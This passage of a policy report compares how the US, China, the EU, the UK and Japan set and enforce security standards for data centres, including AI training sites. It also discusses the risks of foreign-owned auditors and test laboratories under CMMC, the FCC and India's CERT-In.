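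Federal agencies have less freedom. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting its information, and agencies use NIST's controls to do so. In January 2025, the White House budget office added rules for the data centres themselves, under a law passed in 2023. Martorana (2025), in *Implementation Guidance for the Federal Data Center Enhancement Act*, told agencies to do five things:

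- put their chief information officers in charge of buying and running data centres
- monitor operations with automated tools
- consider energy and water use when planning new sites
- work out how much downtime each system can tolerate, and manage the risks to that limit
- meet requirements for information security and physical security

On security, the memo mostly pointed to existing documents. It referred agencies to SP 800-53 for their information systems and to a separate federal process for protecting buildings, because a data centre may need physical defences that SP 800-53 does not cover.

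The rules applied to sites that an agency or its contractor ran, including rented space in a shared commercial building. They normally did not apply to a private data centre that only sold cloud services to many customers. So if the agency at Northfield bought a cloud service, it would follow FedRAMP's process and could ignore the memo, but the memo could apply if the agency rented a locked room there for its own servers.

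Agencies had until 14 January 2026 to make the sites they ran themselves comply. The law and the memo expired at the end of September, so agencies had to meet the full requirements at those sites for only about eight and a half months. Sites run by contractors did not have to comply until their contracts next came up for renewal, so some probably never reached their deadline.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed compliance in *Federal Data Centers*, published on 18 November 2026. It found that 21 of the 24 agencies covered had data centres, and that none of the 21 had fully met all five requirements by August. Only four had fully met the requirement on information and physical security, while the other 17 had partly met it. Nine agencies said they monitored their sites with automated tools, but the documents they supplied did not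 always support this. These figures show that most of the agencies bound by a rule can fall short of full compliance even when the government writes the rule, runs the sites and can demand the evidence. They do not show that the 17 agencies' data centres are insecure, because "partly" covers a wide range.

GAO asked Congress to renew the law or replace it with one that accounts for the growth of AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *A key US data center law covering security and sustainability*, had found no sign of a replacement in June. FISMA still applies, so agencies keep their basic security duties. But this is the second such gap in a few years. The previous federal policy on data centres ran out in September 2022, more than two years before Martorana's memo. No foreign body caused either gap, which shows that a country with full control of its standard can still let it lapse.

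### China

China holds all six powers and gives most of them to its police. Under the Multi-Level Protection Scheme (MLPS), operators grade each of their systems from 1 to 5 by how much harm an attack on it could do to citizens, public order or national security. They register systems at Level 2 or above with the police. A licensed testing firm must examine a Level 3 system at least once a year, and rules from 2007 require a test every six months at Level 4. A data centre that trained models for a ministry would probably be at Level 3 or higher.

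The testers work from a national standard, GB/T 22239. The "T" marks it as recommended, so it is formally voluntary, as NIST's guidance is for private American companies. But the Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in June 2017, makes it mandatory by requiring network operators to follow the scheme. An amended version of the law, in force since 1 January 2026, raises the maximum fine to 10 million yuan (roughly $1.4 million) for the most serious failures.

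A research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security certifies the testing firms, which must be Chinese-owned. Under rules from 2018, the police can also inspect data centre companies on site, copy relevant records and probe their systems remotely. These powers give the police a far stronger right to raw evidence than FedRAMP had with Microsoft.

In China, as in the United States, the operator chooses and pays its own testing firm, which creates a conflict of interest. The ministry can revoke the licence of a lenient tester, but outsiders have almost no way of telling how often it should have done so, because the ministry also receives the test results and publishes little about them.

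### The European Union

In the EU, the six powers are split between the Union and its 27 members. The NIS2 directive, adopted in December 2022, lists data centre services among the sectors of high criticality. Medium-sized and larger providers must manage their security risks in ten areas, including supply chains, access control and incident handling. After a significant incident, they have 24 hours to send an early warning, 72 hours to send a fuller notification and a month to send a final report.

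The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to pass by 17 October 2024. In May 2025, the European Commission sent formal warnings to 19 countries that had not reported full compliance. For data centre and cloud providers, the Commission set out the technical requirements in Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, which applies directly in every member state. It adapted these requirements from European and international standards, including ISO/IEC 27001, and made them binding. The directive and the regulation are both in force, although in January 2026 the Commission proposed amendments to the directive.

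National authorities enforce the rules. They can inspect a large provider's site, demand evidence and order an audit at the provider's expense. As a last resort, they can suspend an existing certification or authorisation, but they cannot refuse a licence, because NIS2 does not require one. The maximum fine for the largest providers must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

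A country may have no authority over a data centre on its own soil. NIS2 places a data centre provider under the jurisdiction of the member state where it has its main establishment, usually where it makes its cybersecurity decisions. If Northfield's operator built a site in Finland and ran its security from Dublin, the Irish authority would supervise it. Finland could ask Ireland for help. It could also still set its own conditions for Finnish government data, because the directive leaves national security to the member states.

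NIS2 may also not cover some of the most important AI data centres. Its preamble excludes data centres that a company owns and operates for its own purposes. An AI developer's private training site might therefore fall outside the data centre category, though the developer could still be covered for another reason, such as selling cloud services.

### The United Kingdom

Britain's existing Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations of 2018 implemented the EU's first directive on network security, but Britain has been free to rewrite them since leaving the EU. The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would make data centres an essential service under those regulations. As introduced, it covers commercial data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt and in-house ones with at least ten. A large training cluster uses far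 more than ten megawatts, so the Bill would cover private training sites that NIS2 may not cover.

The UK government argues in a factsheet that current rules do not reflect how much depends on data centres. It reports that 28% of British businesses and 62% of large ones rely on data centre services, and that an outage cost one hospital trust £1.4 million in unplanned technology spending.

None of this binds data centres yet. MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026) reports that the Bill passed from the Commons to the House of Lords in June. It was still a Bill on 10 September, when the law firm Gowling WLG last updated its guide, *Regulating data centres*, and it does not appear to have become law by early December. Royal assent alone would not start the new duties. The guide explains that ministers intend to bring them into force through secondary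 legislation, and that the technology department will also have to write new codes of practice.

The Bill would give ministers a great deal of control. BCLP's *Meeting the cyber security challenge* lists powers to make regulations, issue codes of practice, set priorities for regulators and give directions on national security grounds. But MPs voted by 255 to 77 against requiring the government to publish a "Digital Sovereignty Strategy" on foreign interference and reliance on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, an account of the Commons debate of 16 June.

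### Japan

Japan's planned system is the least advanced of the five. In October 2026, 三村 (2026), in *政府、データセンター・クラウドに安全認証制度を創設へ*, reported that the government would create a security certification for data centres and cloud services, amid a debate about excluding companies linked to China and Russia. According to Vesti.az's *Nikkei*, a summary of an article in the Japanese newspaper of that name, two ministries would check operators, the reliability of their services and their equipment suppliers, and could issue warnings or suspend a data centre. The aim is in effect to keep Chinese companies out. The government intends to submit the necessary bills to parliament in 2027 and start the system after that.

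As of December 2026, Japan has a plan but no law, and it has no register of data centres. In a paper for the experts advising on the country's economic security law, the Cabinet Secretariat argued that the state needs measures to protect data centres and clouds against acts from abroad, and a way to find out from operators where the country's data centres are.

Japan already has some of the six powers. Its Information System Security Management and Assessment Program (ISMAP) keeps a list of cloud services that have passed an audit and that government bodies can buy. The ISMAP controls combine international standards with Japanese government rules and parts of SP 800-53, which makes ISMAP a good example of adapting a foreign text. Japan also registers security auditors for their technical quality. METI's *サイバーセキュリティ・サービス事業者の信頼性強化に向けた制度（中間とりまとめ）* (2026), an interim report from the economy ministry,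 describes a planned additional certification that would be stricter, covering matters such as an audit firm's shareholders and where it stores its clients' data. The ministry wants to start it by March 2028.

According to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026), the Japanese government gained new rights to information on 1 October 2026. Designated operators of critical infrastructure must notify it of certain systems and report serious incidents. Those with existing systems have six months to send their first notifications.

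| Country or union | Who writes the text | What binds data centres in December 2026 | Who recognises auditors | Who can demand raw evidence | Who approves or suspends | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NIST | FISMA for federal systems; the federal data centre rules have expired; NIST's standards are voluntary for private sites | FedRAMP, on A2LA's advice, for federal cloud services | Agencies, for the services they use | An agency official, for federal use only | Loss of federal work; claims for fraud |
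| China | State standards bodies, with the police ministry | The Cybersecurity Law and MLPS | An institute of the police ministry | Police | Police accept the filing and can order corrections | Fines up to 10 million yuan |
| European Union | EU institutions, drawing on international standards | NIS2, through national laws, and Regulation 2024/2690 | Each member state | The authority where the provider has its main establishment | No licence needed; that authority can suspend an existing certification | Maximum of at least €10 million or 2% of turnover for the largest providers |
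| United Kingdom | Ministers, under the Bill | Nothing specific to data centres until the Bill is passed and brought into force | The regulator can approve inspectors | The regulator, under the Bill | No licence planned; ministers could give directions | Up to £17 million or 4% of turnover in the Bill as introduced |
| Japan | Ministries; ISMAP adapts foreign texts | ISMAP for government cloud purchases; the general certification is only planned | The economy ministry's register, with a stricter level planned | Ministries, under the plan | Ministries could warn or suspend, under the plan | Not yet published |

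### What a country gains by writing its own text

The best argument for a national text is that countries face different enemies. Japan worries about Chinese suppliers, but China sits on the ISO committees that write security standards, so those committees are very unlikely to adopt a rule that excludes Chinese firms. A government may also know from secret intelligence that spies are exploiting a particular weakness in cooling equipment. It can add a control against this to its national text without explaining why, but it could not easily persuade an international committee to do the same without revealing what it knows.

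A national standard can also cover facilities that other standards omit. The British threshold for in-house data centres is a modest example. It matters more for AI than for most industries because developers often train their best models in data centres they do not share.

Governments also hope to change their own rules faster than international standards, which can be very slow to change. クラウド Watch's *NRIセキュア、「ISO/IEC 27017:2026」に基づくクラウドセキュリティ認証取得の支援サービスを開始* (2026) reports that a Japanese security firm began helping companies with the new edition of ISO/IEC 27017, the international standard for cloud security controls, on 30 November. The previous edition dated from 2015. If a standard changes every 11 years, the next edition comes an average of five and a half years after a threat that appears at a random time. By comparison, AI models took eight months to go from their first success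 against AISI's small test network to beating its hardest one.

The five systems give little support to the idea that national standards are faster. China needs nobody's consent, yet it took 11 years to replace the 2008 edition of GB/T 22239. The 2019 edition has extra requirements for cloud computing, mobile networks, connected devices and industrial control systems, but none for training AI models. Britain has not been bound by EU law since the end of 2020, yet the EU's NIS2 has covered data centres since 2024 and the British Bill still does not. In Japan, the Cabinet Secretariat's *経済安全保障推進法改正に関する提言骨子（データセキュリティ）* (2026) set out an expert council's case for new data security measures in January, but the data centre scheme will not start for at least another year.

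Whether a change needs a vote in parliament seems to matter more. FedRAMP could rewrite its rules this year because Congress had left the details to officials. The British Bill would give ministers similar freedom, and the EU used the same method when the Commission wrote the detailed rules for data centres. The drawback is weaker scrutiny, since a minister can loosen a requirement as quickly as tighten it.

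A country can also avoid waiting for an international body without writing a whole standard. It can adopt ISO/IEC 27017 and publish a short supplement each year with only the changes it needs. The supplements would cover new threats about six months after they appear, on average.

### What it can lose

Foreign reviewers have no reason to protect another government's reputation or its spies. In 2018, national delegations at ISO refused to include Simon and Speck, two encryption methods from the US National Security Agency (NSA), in an international standard for small devices. Experts from several countries friendly to the United States had distrusted the methods. Their objections would have mattered much less if the NSA had needed only American approval.

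International review can fail too. ISO had earlier accepted Dual EC, a method of generating random numbers that also appeared in a NIST standard. In 2007 cryptographers showed that its designer could have built in a back door, a flaw they could find from the published text without sitting on a standards committee. NIST withdrew the method in 2014, after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had built one in.

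A country can therefore keep most of the benefit of outside review if it publishes its drafts and takes foreign comments seriously, as NIST does. It loses more of that benefit if it keeps the detailed criteria secret. Japan will face this choice with its forthcoming scheme. Publishing a list of distrusted suppliers may cause a diplomatic quarrel, but operators won't know what they may buy if the list is secret.

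The shortage of experts is a harder problem. Suppose the country of ten million has 60 data centres, and each yearly audit takes four specialists six weeks. That comes to 1,440 specialist-weeks a year, or 32 people working 45 weeks each. The country also needs people to write the standard, check the auditors and advise the officials who approve sites. Operators will try to hire all of these people, usually at higher pay.

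Even large countries have trouble here. The American agencies that GAO examined struggled despite having NIST's guidance and a year to prepare. In Japan, IPA's *サイバーセキュリティお助け隊サービス（新類型）実証事業* describes the difficulty for the companies that have to comply. IPA, a government technology agency, is preparing to run a new national rating of suppliers' security, and it notes that many small firms may find it hard to understand the requirements for the three-star level or to tell how far they are from meeting them. About 10,900 companies had used IPA's existing support service by March 2026, but that service meets only some of the three-star requirements, so IPA is testing a new kind of support. A data centre operator can afford better advice than a small parts supplier, but its own security depends partly on such suppliers.

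Local companies may also capture a national standard, by shaping it to suit their own products or to shut out rivals. *「國產安心論」不再適用？* (吳, 2026) describes a private Japanese rating that invites this suspicion, called Nihondo (roughly "degree of Japaneseness"). It gives security products up to 2,580 points for how far a company can run and repair them from within Japan. Companies assess themselves, the detailed scoring method is secret, and the organisation behind the rating accepts corporate sponsors. Its representative, Hagiwara, says that staff review the self-assessments, and wants to bring in outside auditors later. Hagiwara also says that sponsors do not score better, which may well be true, but buyers cannot check it.

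Japan's government cloud is a more encouraging case. The Digital Agency had used only American providers before 2023, when it conditionally chose a Japanese company, Sakura Internet, and gave it until March 2026 to meet the technical requirements. Jiji Press' *Sakura Internet Formally Selected as "Govt Cloud" Provider* reported its formal selection that month, alongside four American companies. The extra time was a kind of favour to a local firm, but the agency did not write a separate, easier standard for it.

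The United States has the opposite problem. It has no mandatory standard for private sites, so its largest data centre owners do not need to capture one.

Most countries would probably do best to adapt an international text. Rules on passwords, logging and backups need not differ between Japan and Finland, and a country that rewrites them takes up the time of scarce experts for almost no gain. Those experts would do more good writing a supplement on the threats that the international text leaves out, and examining the raw evidence before officials approve a site. Writing a complete standard makes sense for a country that has an institution like NIST, or that distrusts the international committees enough to accept the extra work.

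### Local storage and domestic ownership

Politicians often treat national control as a matter of keeping data inside the country. Japan's own scheme does not require this. Hamamoto (2026), in *ISMAP Never Says "Keep the Data in Japan*, searched all 45 pages of the ISMAP control standard and found no mention of Japan or of cross-border transfers. On location, the provider has to tell customers which countries may hold their data and assess the risk that foreign law could reach it. Japan's officials still decide which services to list, so they can exercise control over data stored elsewhere. (Hamamoto's company sells software in this market, but anyone can repeat the search.)

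Estonia goes further and keeps copies of important state databases in a data centre in Luxembourg. Under a 2017 agreement between the two countries, Luxembourg's officials may not enter the Estonian rooms without permission. Estonia sets the rules there, although it depends on Luxembourg to honour the agreement. Conversely, in the Finnish example, the servers and data would be in Finland but the authority with the right to inspect them would be in Dublin.

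Domestic ownership does not give a government control over data centre security. Most of America's largest data centres belong to American companies, but the federal government has few powers over their security unless it is a customer. Japan relied entirely on American companies for its government cloud until this year, yet it set the technical requirements and chose which companies to admit. Foreign ownership creates its own risks, particularly when the owner's home government can give it orders, but a country with strong powers of inspection and approval can detect some of those risks and refuse to accept them.

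Nihondo's designers have tried to measure control without using nationality as a proxy. Hagiwara says that after a serious incident, the Japanese branches of foreign vendors often have to wait for headquarters to answer or send logs. A foreign vendor can raise its score by letting its Japanese branch decide on repairs and product changes, while a Japanese company that relies on engineers overseas will score poorly. Nationality still plays some part, because a company's headquarters must be in a country that has ratified the Budapest Convention, an international treaty on cybercrime.

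Sellers have an interest in blurring these distinctions. *The Sovereignty Gap in Compute*, from the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, argues that companies market data centres as "sovereign" without saying what the buyer will control. It distinguishes seven things a buyer might want: power supply, data security, disconnection from the internet, physical isolation, a trustworthy supply chain, freedom from foreign legal orders, and trust between the people involved. According to the paper, providers routinely deliver data security and physical isolation but cannot deliver a trustworthy supply chain or freedom from foreign legal orders.

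The list is useful for a customer writing a contract, but it omits the powers to set and enforce security requirements, which belong to a government rather than a buyer. The tax office at Northfield's second site could buy all seven items on the list and still have no right to see the auditor's test results.

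## Rules on foreign-owned auditors and test laboratories

Northfield's second site is in a country of ten million people that needs about 32 full-time specialists to audit its 60 data centres every year. Suppose it has only 12, so the tax office lets a foreign firm audit the site. Six weeks later, the auditors leave the country with network diagrams, the firmware versions of 60 servers, a list of alarms that failed to go off, and a note that any laptop plugged into a management switch can reach the BMCs.

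A domestic firm would hold the same file and would also want to please the operator that pays it. A foreign firm brings extra risks because another government has power over it.

### Four risks of a foreign auditor

The auditor's file records the site's weaknesses. An attacker who gets it can skip weeks of probing that the security team might have noticed and go straight to a target such as the management switch. Parts of the file stay useful to an attacker even after the operator has fixed every finding, because a site's basic layout rarely changes.

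Audit firms are worth attacking. In 2017, Deloitte, one of the four largest accounting firms, confirmed that intruders had got into its email system and said the attack had affected few clients. But this was a theft from an auditor, and it could have happened to a domestic firm too.

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates devices that emit radio waves, worries about leaks from test laboratories, which see new products before release. The FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2026), for example, cites reports that Chinese phone makers imitated the iPhone X soon after its release. It does not name a laboratory that leaked the design, and the imitators could have bought the phone and copied it.

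A foreign government might also order the auditor to hand over the file. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, for instance, requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. The FCC argues that a laboratory subject to such a law cannot credibly show that it is independent, but gives no case in which a government forced a laboratory to cooperate. Such orders would normally be secret, so few would become public even if they were common.

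In 2012, the US Securities and Exchange Commission took action against the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting firms for refusing to hand over their working papers on Chinese companies listed in the United States. The firms said Chinese secrecy law forbade them to do so. A judge ordered a six-month suspension in 2014, and the firms settled in 2015 for $500,000 each. The papers were financial and the regulator had good reason to want them, but a security auditor with duties in two countries could face the same conflict.

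The auditor might also pass a site or a product that it should fail, perhaps to help a company from its own country or to leave a weakness that its government could exploit. This is hard to prove because a deliberate false pass looks like an ordinary mistake. There is good evidence of false test reports from a Chinese laboratory, but as explained below, they look more like fraud than espionage.

Finally, the auditor might leave during a dispute between the two countries. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the four largest accounting firms cut ties with their Russian businesses. Local staff carried on under new firm names, so most clients did not suddenly lose their auditors. The tax office could be worse off if a foreign firm that kept its working papers abroad left halfway through a security audit.

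### The American rule for defence assessors

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a US Defense Department scheme, has detailed rules on the foreign ties of its private auditors. It covers defence contractors that handle sensitive government information, not data centres as such, so it would apply to Northfield's operator only if the operator took on that kind of defence work.

The Code of Federal Regulations sets out the requirements for auditors, which CMMC calls assessors, in *CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)*. When the department's security agency asks, a firm that wants to become an assessor fills in Standard Form 328, a certificate of foreign interests. On it the firm states, among other things, whether foreigners own 5% or more of its shares, whether any sit on its board, and how much of its income comes from abroad.

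The firm then undergoes a national security review of whether it can be trusted with contractors' information. Reviewers consider factors such as the foreign country's record of spying on the United States and whether a foreign government owns part of the firm. The CMMC programme office makes the decision. The rule sets no maximum foreign share, so a firm 20% owned by a British pension fund might pass, while one 6% owned by a hostile state's fund might fail.

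Government assessors then audit the computer systems of each firm that passes, applying the requirements that its clients will have to meet. This is a sensible way to protect what the firm learns about its clients' weaknesses, and it would be useful for domestically owned firms too.

Everyone on the assessment team, and the person who checks the quality of the team's work, needs a Tier 3 background investigation. The investigation starts from the questionnaire used for national security jobs, but it does not lead to a security clearance. Staff who are not eligible for the investigation must meet an equivalent standard that the Defense Department sets, which might allow some foreign citizens to take part.

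After authorisation, an assessor must report any change in its answers on Form 328 within 15 business days. For example, if a foreign state's investment fund buys 12% of an assessor on Monday 1 March 2027, the assessor must report this by Monday 22 March. It loses its authorisation if the government finds the new owner unacceptable. But the rule does not require approval before the sale, so the fund could own its share for three weeks before the government learns of it.

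An assessor that loses its authorisation cannot carry out new audits, but it may still hold records from past ones. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, assessors normally keep their working papers for six years, so the fund would own part of a firm that holds records of hundreds of contractors' weaknesses. A contractor could reduce this risk by requiring the assessor to return or destroy the papers if the assessor's ownership changes, provided the programme office agrees.

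### The pause of July 2026

Contractors could assess themselves in the scheme's first phase. The second phase would have required many of them to pass an audit by an authorised assessor from 10 November 2026. On 13 July, the Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, suspended the second phase. The department's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) announced a 60-day review and blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" for driving innovative companies out of defence work.

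There were also too few assessors. *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 companies needed an audit and only about 100 accredited assessors could provide one. *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Poireault, 2026) gives an earlier official estimate of 80,000 companies. Certificates last three years, so even at the lower figure each assessor would have had to complete about 270 audits a year, more than one every working day.

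Assessors are firms, not individuals, so a large one could run several audits at once, but few could manage that many. In May, *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) had reported experts' view that the scheme needed thousands of assessors to reduce waiting times and fees. According to GovConWire, a trade publication, the head of the Small Business Administration put the cost of compliance at up to nearly $600,000, which covers far more than the auditor's fee.

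Officials did not attribute the shortage to the foreign-interest review when they explained the pause. Firms can fail to become assessors for many reasons, and a shortage this large would probably exist without any limits on foreign owners. But with only about 100 assessors, each firm that the review excludes matters more.

The pause did not repeal the rule for assessors, and contractors must still protect government information. They now assess themselves, and the government checks some of them. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, reports that officials told contracting staff to remove the outside audits from new tenders, and from existing contracts at the next opportunity.

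Self-assessed scores may be inaccurate. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reported in August that contractors' average scores had never been higher, but that many contractors doubted their own. Even so, over half of the more than 1,100 responses to the department's review supported the pause (SC Media, *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback*, 2026). By late October, the department's task force had outlined short- and medium-term reforms (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026).

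### What the FCC's laboratories test

The FCC's rules on foreign laboratories are stricter than CMMC's, but the laboratories do a very different job from CMMC's assessors. They test whether a phone, router or other device stays within limits on radio power and frequency, whether it interferes with other equipment, and whether its radiation is safe for people. They also test some phones for compatibility with hearing aids. These tests are not designed to find a back door in the firmware.

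A separate certification body reads the laboratory's report and decides whether to approve the device. It must refuse equipment that the government has listed as a national security threat. All the certification bodies are in the United States or in countries that have a mutual recognition agreement with it, which means each country accepts the other's tests. But most testing happens in China. In *FCC bans Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026), FCC chairman Brendan Carr puts China's share in 2025 at 82% and the share of American laboratories at about 4%.

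The rules give AI data centres little direct protection. Manufacturers of many products without a radio transmitter, including most servers, can declare compliance themselves without using an FCC-recognised laboratory. The FCC considered requiring accredited laboratories for these products too, but did not adopt the requirement in April. Even a clean laboratory report would give no information about the security of a server's BMC.

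### From ownership to location

In May 2025, the FCC barred laboratories and certification bodies that a "prohibited entity" owns, controls or directs. Prohibited entities include the governments of countries the United States classes as foreign adversaries, as well as companies on several security and sanctions lists. A holding of 10% of the shares or votes counts as ownership or control, and laboratories must report holdings of 5% or more. They normally have 30 days to report a change, about a week longer than CMMC assessors have.

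By April 2026, the FCC had refused or removed 23 laboratories. Its published list includes state research institutes and a laboratory of the network equipment maker New H3C. One company, KSIGN (Guangdong) Testing, appears twice, so the number of companies may be slightly lower. Having a Western partner did not exempt a laboratory that the Chinese state partly owned. Three of the entries were joint ventures between a Chinese state inspection group and UL, CSA or TÜV Rheinland, respected testing organisations from the United States, Canada and Germany.

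After that count, the case of SGS-CSTC in Shenzhen showed how hard it can be to judge who controls a laboratory. According to Eleos Compliance's *FCC Proceeding to Withdraw Recognition of Accredited Test Laboratory*, SGS, a Swiss testing group, owns most of the company, but a Chinese state-owned partner appoints 30% of the board, including the chairman. The FCC found that the laboratory had not sufficiently shown its independence from Chinese state control and gave it 35 days to respond with details of its owners, contracts and board appointments. D'Attaray's *FCC Removes Chinese Lab From Device Testing Program Over State-Owned Stake* (2026) reported its removal in November.

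The FCC's approach is easier to apply than CMMC's case-by-case review because anyone can check a shareholding against a 10% threshold. It also lets the FCC remove a laboratory without proof of wrongdoing. This is defensible for a preventive rule, since proof of spying might come only after the damage. However, the removals should not be treated as evidence that 23 laboratories spied or falsified results.

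A ban on state-owned laboratories leaves a large gap because it does not cover a privately owned laboratory in Shenzhen, even though the Chinese government has power over its staff and premises. The FCC says governments have the most influence over laboratories they own but can also influence others that operate on their territory. In April it therefore began requiring laboratories to disclose how many employees do FCC work and where.

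At the same time, the FCC proposed a rule based on location. It would stop recognising laboratories in any country that has no reciprocal agreement with the United States, phasing them out over two years (FCC, 2026). Until 2015, the FCC had limited testing to the United States and countries with such agreements. According to a statement issued with the proposal, lifting that limit moved more than 75% of testing to countries that refuse these agreements. The commissioners adopted the ban on 29 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 December 2028.

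This rule has a security aim and a trade aim, which do not always align. In April, the FCC's list of countries with a suitable agreement did not include India or Thailand, although the United States classes neither as an adversary. A country can get its laboratories accepted by signing a trade deal, even if the deal does nothing to make them harder to infiltrate. The FCC does have a practical argument for agreements, because it struggles to enforce its rules abroad. It says some foreign companies have used the international procedure for serving legal papers to avoid responsibility for repeated violations.

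### The copied test reports

In June 2026, the FCC acted against a laboratory for false results rather than foreign ownership. The FCC's *In Latest ‘Bad Labs’ Move, Chairman Carr Announces Enforcement Action* (2026) describes 33 product approvals that had apparently relied on identical reports from SLG-CPC, a laboratory in Dongguan, China, even though the products were often completely different. The published list sorts the approvals into 14 groups and includes three approvals twice, so only 30 are distinct.

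SLG-CPC admitted submitting false reports and blamed "inadequate, non-systematic review procedures" among its reviewers. The laboratory had supported about 300 applications since the FCC recognised it in 2021 (FCC 2026), so the copied reports affected roughly a tenth of its work. The share may be higher, because the FCC may not have found all the copied reports.

The evidence points to ordinary fraud, or extreme carelessness, more than to foreign direction. Copying old data saves a laboratory the time and expense of testing, and SLG-CPC did it for many unrelated products. A government that wanted to get one dangerous device into the United States would have little reason to have reports copied for dozens of others, because that made discovery more likely. The FCC's case against SLG-CPC also rests on false results, not on state ownership or orders from Beijing.

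This does not rule out that foreign governments direct laboratories elsewhere. A laboratory helping its government would probably write one careful false report unlike any other, which a search for duplicates would miss. Spies can also use corrupt laboratories, and may only have to pay the usual price for a false pass.

The ownership ban did not stop SLG-CPC, which was not among the 23. Accreditation by A2LA, an American body that also vets FedRAMP's auditors, did not stop it either. A simple comparison of the reports could have revealed the problem. A computer can check all of the about 45,000 possible pairs of 300 reports in minutes, and the same method would catch copied results from an American laboratory.

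### India's approved list

India gives more weight to approving and monitoring its auditors than to banning foreign ties. The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the national cybersecurity agency, keeps a public list of around 200 approved audit firms, from which government bodies and many regulated companies choose. Before listing a firm, CERT-In tests its practical skill at finding flaws, which shareholding limits and background checks cannot measure.

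Each firm's public profile shows whether it is a subsidiary of a foreign company and whether it has foreign partners. Such links do not automatically keep a firm off the list, which has included Indian members of international networks such as Deloitte and KPMG. Customers can use the profile to decide whether a foreign link matters for the job. For example, a ministry with military data might avoid a firm that a hospital would use.

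CERT-In's audit guidelines of July 2025 tightened the rules for approved firms. The guidelines call for an audit at least once a year, and the kinds of audit they describe include tests of AI systems and physical access. Auditors must keep clients' data on protected systems in India and report basic information about each audit to CERT-In. The agency can suspend or remove a firm that does poor work.

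Keeping the files in India makes it easier for Indian courts and investigators to reach them, but it does not stop someone abroad with a password from reading them, or the firm's foreign parent from asking an employee what the audit found. A firm's disclosed profile is only as reliable as the firm's answers and CERT-In's checks on them.

| | CMMC assessors | FCC test laboratories | India's approved auditors |
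|---|---|---|---|
| What they check | Defence contractors' protection of sensitive information | Radio emissions and related safety of devices | Security of public and private organisations' systems |
| Foreign ties | Case-by-case review with no fixed limit in the rule | Ban at 10% for listed entities; ban by location from December 2028 | Public disclosure of foreign parents and partners |
| Staff | Background investigation or an equivalent | Disclosure of numbers and locations | Practical skills tests for firms |
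| Evidence | Assessor keeps working papers for six years | Report goes to the certification body and the FCC | Auditor keeps clients' data on systems in India |
| Position in December 2026 | Rule remains, but compulsory private audits are on hold | Ownership ban in force | In force |

### The case against exclusion

If the country with 12 specialists bars foreign auditors, it can audit only 22 or 23 of its 60 data centres a year, so the average site would wait nearly three years between audits. A foreign auditor might reveal a weakness to its home government, but without an audit the operator might not find the weakness at all. For most sites, the longer wait is probably the greater danger, unless that government is a likely attacker.

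The United States faces a similar shortage on a larger scale. In 2024, according to figures cited by the FCC, American laboratories tested 3.6% of approved devices and laboratories in agreement countries tested another 12.5%. If the number of devices stays the same and no more countries sign agreements, these laboratories will have to do about six times as much work by December 2028. Some Chinese laboratories may open branches in agreement countries, which would ease the shortage but bring back some of the questions about ownership.

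Prices will probably rise while that capacity grows. According to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to revoke FCC restrictions on China-based testing, certification bodies* (2026), China's commerce ministry predicts higher testing costs and slower product launches. China has an interest in saying so, but a ban on the laboratories that do four-fifths of the work would probably cause at least one of these. In April, the FCC did not estimate the cost of moving tests, because companies could then choose whether to move, but from 2028 they will have to.

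Less competition can also make audits worse. If only three domestic firms understand accelerator firmware, they can charge more and have less reason to improve. A foreign firm may also be more willing to criticise a powerful local company, since it does not depend on the same officials and customers. The excluded country's firms lose work, and its government may respond. China's ministry has threatened "further necessary measures", and its market regulator has argued that the American rules breach world trade law. The FCC replied that the provisions China cited do not cover the recognition of testing bodies. China itself requires its data centre testers to be Chinese-owned, but it could still retaliate against American companies in other industries.

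A ban is still right in some cases. The tax office, for example, should not let a firm that answers to a likely attacker map its management network, no matter how short of auditors it is. But a ban is only a partial solution, because a foreign intelligence service can recruit or hack the staff of a domestic firm.

### Conditions short of a ban

A government can accept a foreign firm but require its staff to live in the country, where it can vet them and prosecute them if they leak information. But as A2LA told the FCC, laboratory staff may work remotely from another country, so a domestic office address is weak evidence of where they work. The rule has to cover everyone who can open the audit file, including the firm's IT administrators.

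Britain applied a strong version of this approach to Huawei. In 2010, the Chinese company opened a centre in Banbury where British staff with high security clearances examined its products, and a board led by the head of the NCSC later oversaw the work. Although Huawei owned and funded the centre, the board reported in 2019 that the company's software engineering had serious flaws and that it could give only limited assurance. A foreign-owned laboratory can therefore expose its owner's failings if its staff and their supervisors answer to the host country. But the arrangement was expensive, and few small countries could copy it.

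The evidence can also stay on site. Northfield's operator could give the auditors a room with its own computers, let them write the report there, and search their bags as they leave. CMMC has a useful way to check such evidence later. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Government Roles and Responsibilities*, the assessors record each piece of evidence's name and hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The government can keep the hashes while the contractor keeps the files, and in a dispute a reviewer can check that nobody has replaced the evidence.

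Auditors can remember what they read even if the files stay on site, and the most valuable finding in the report may be as short as "Any laptop on a management switch reaches the BMCs". Domestic specialists should therefore carry out the tests that could reveal a route to the model weights or the management network. A foreign firm could do the rest, such as reviewing training records, power supplies and visitor logs, with much less risk.

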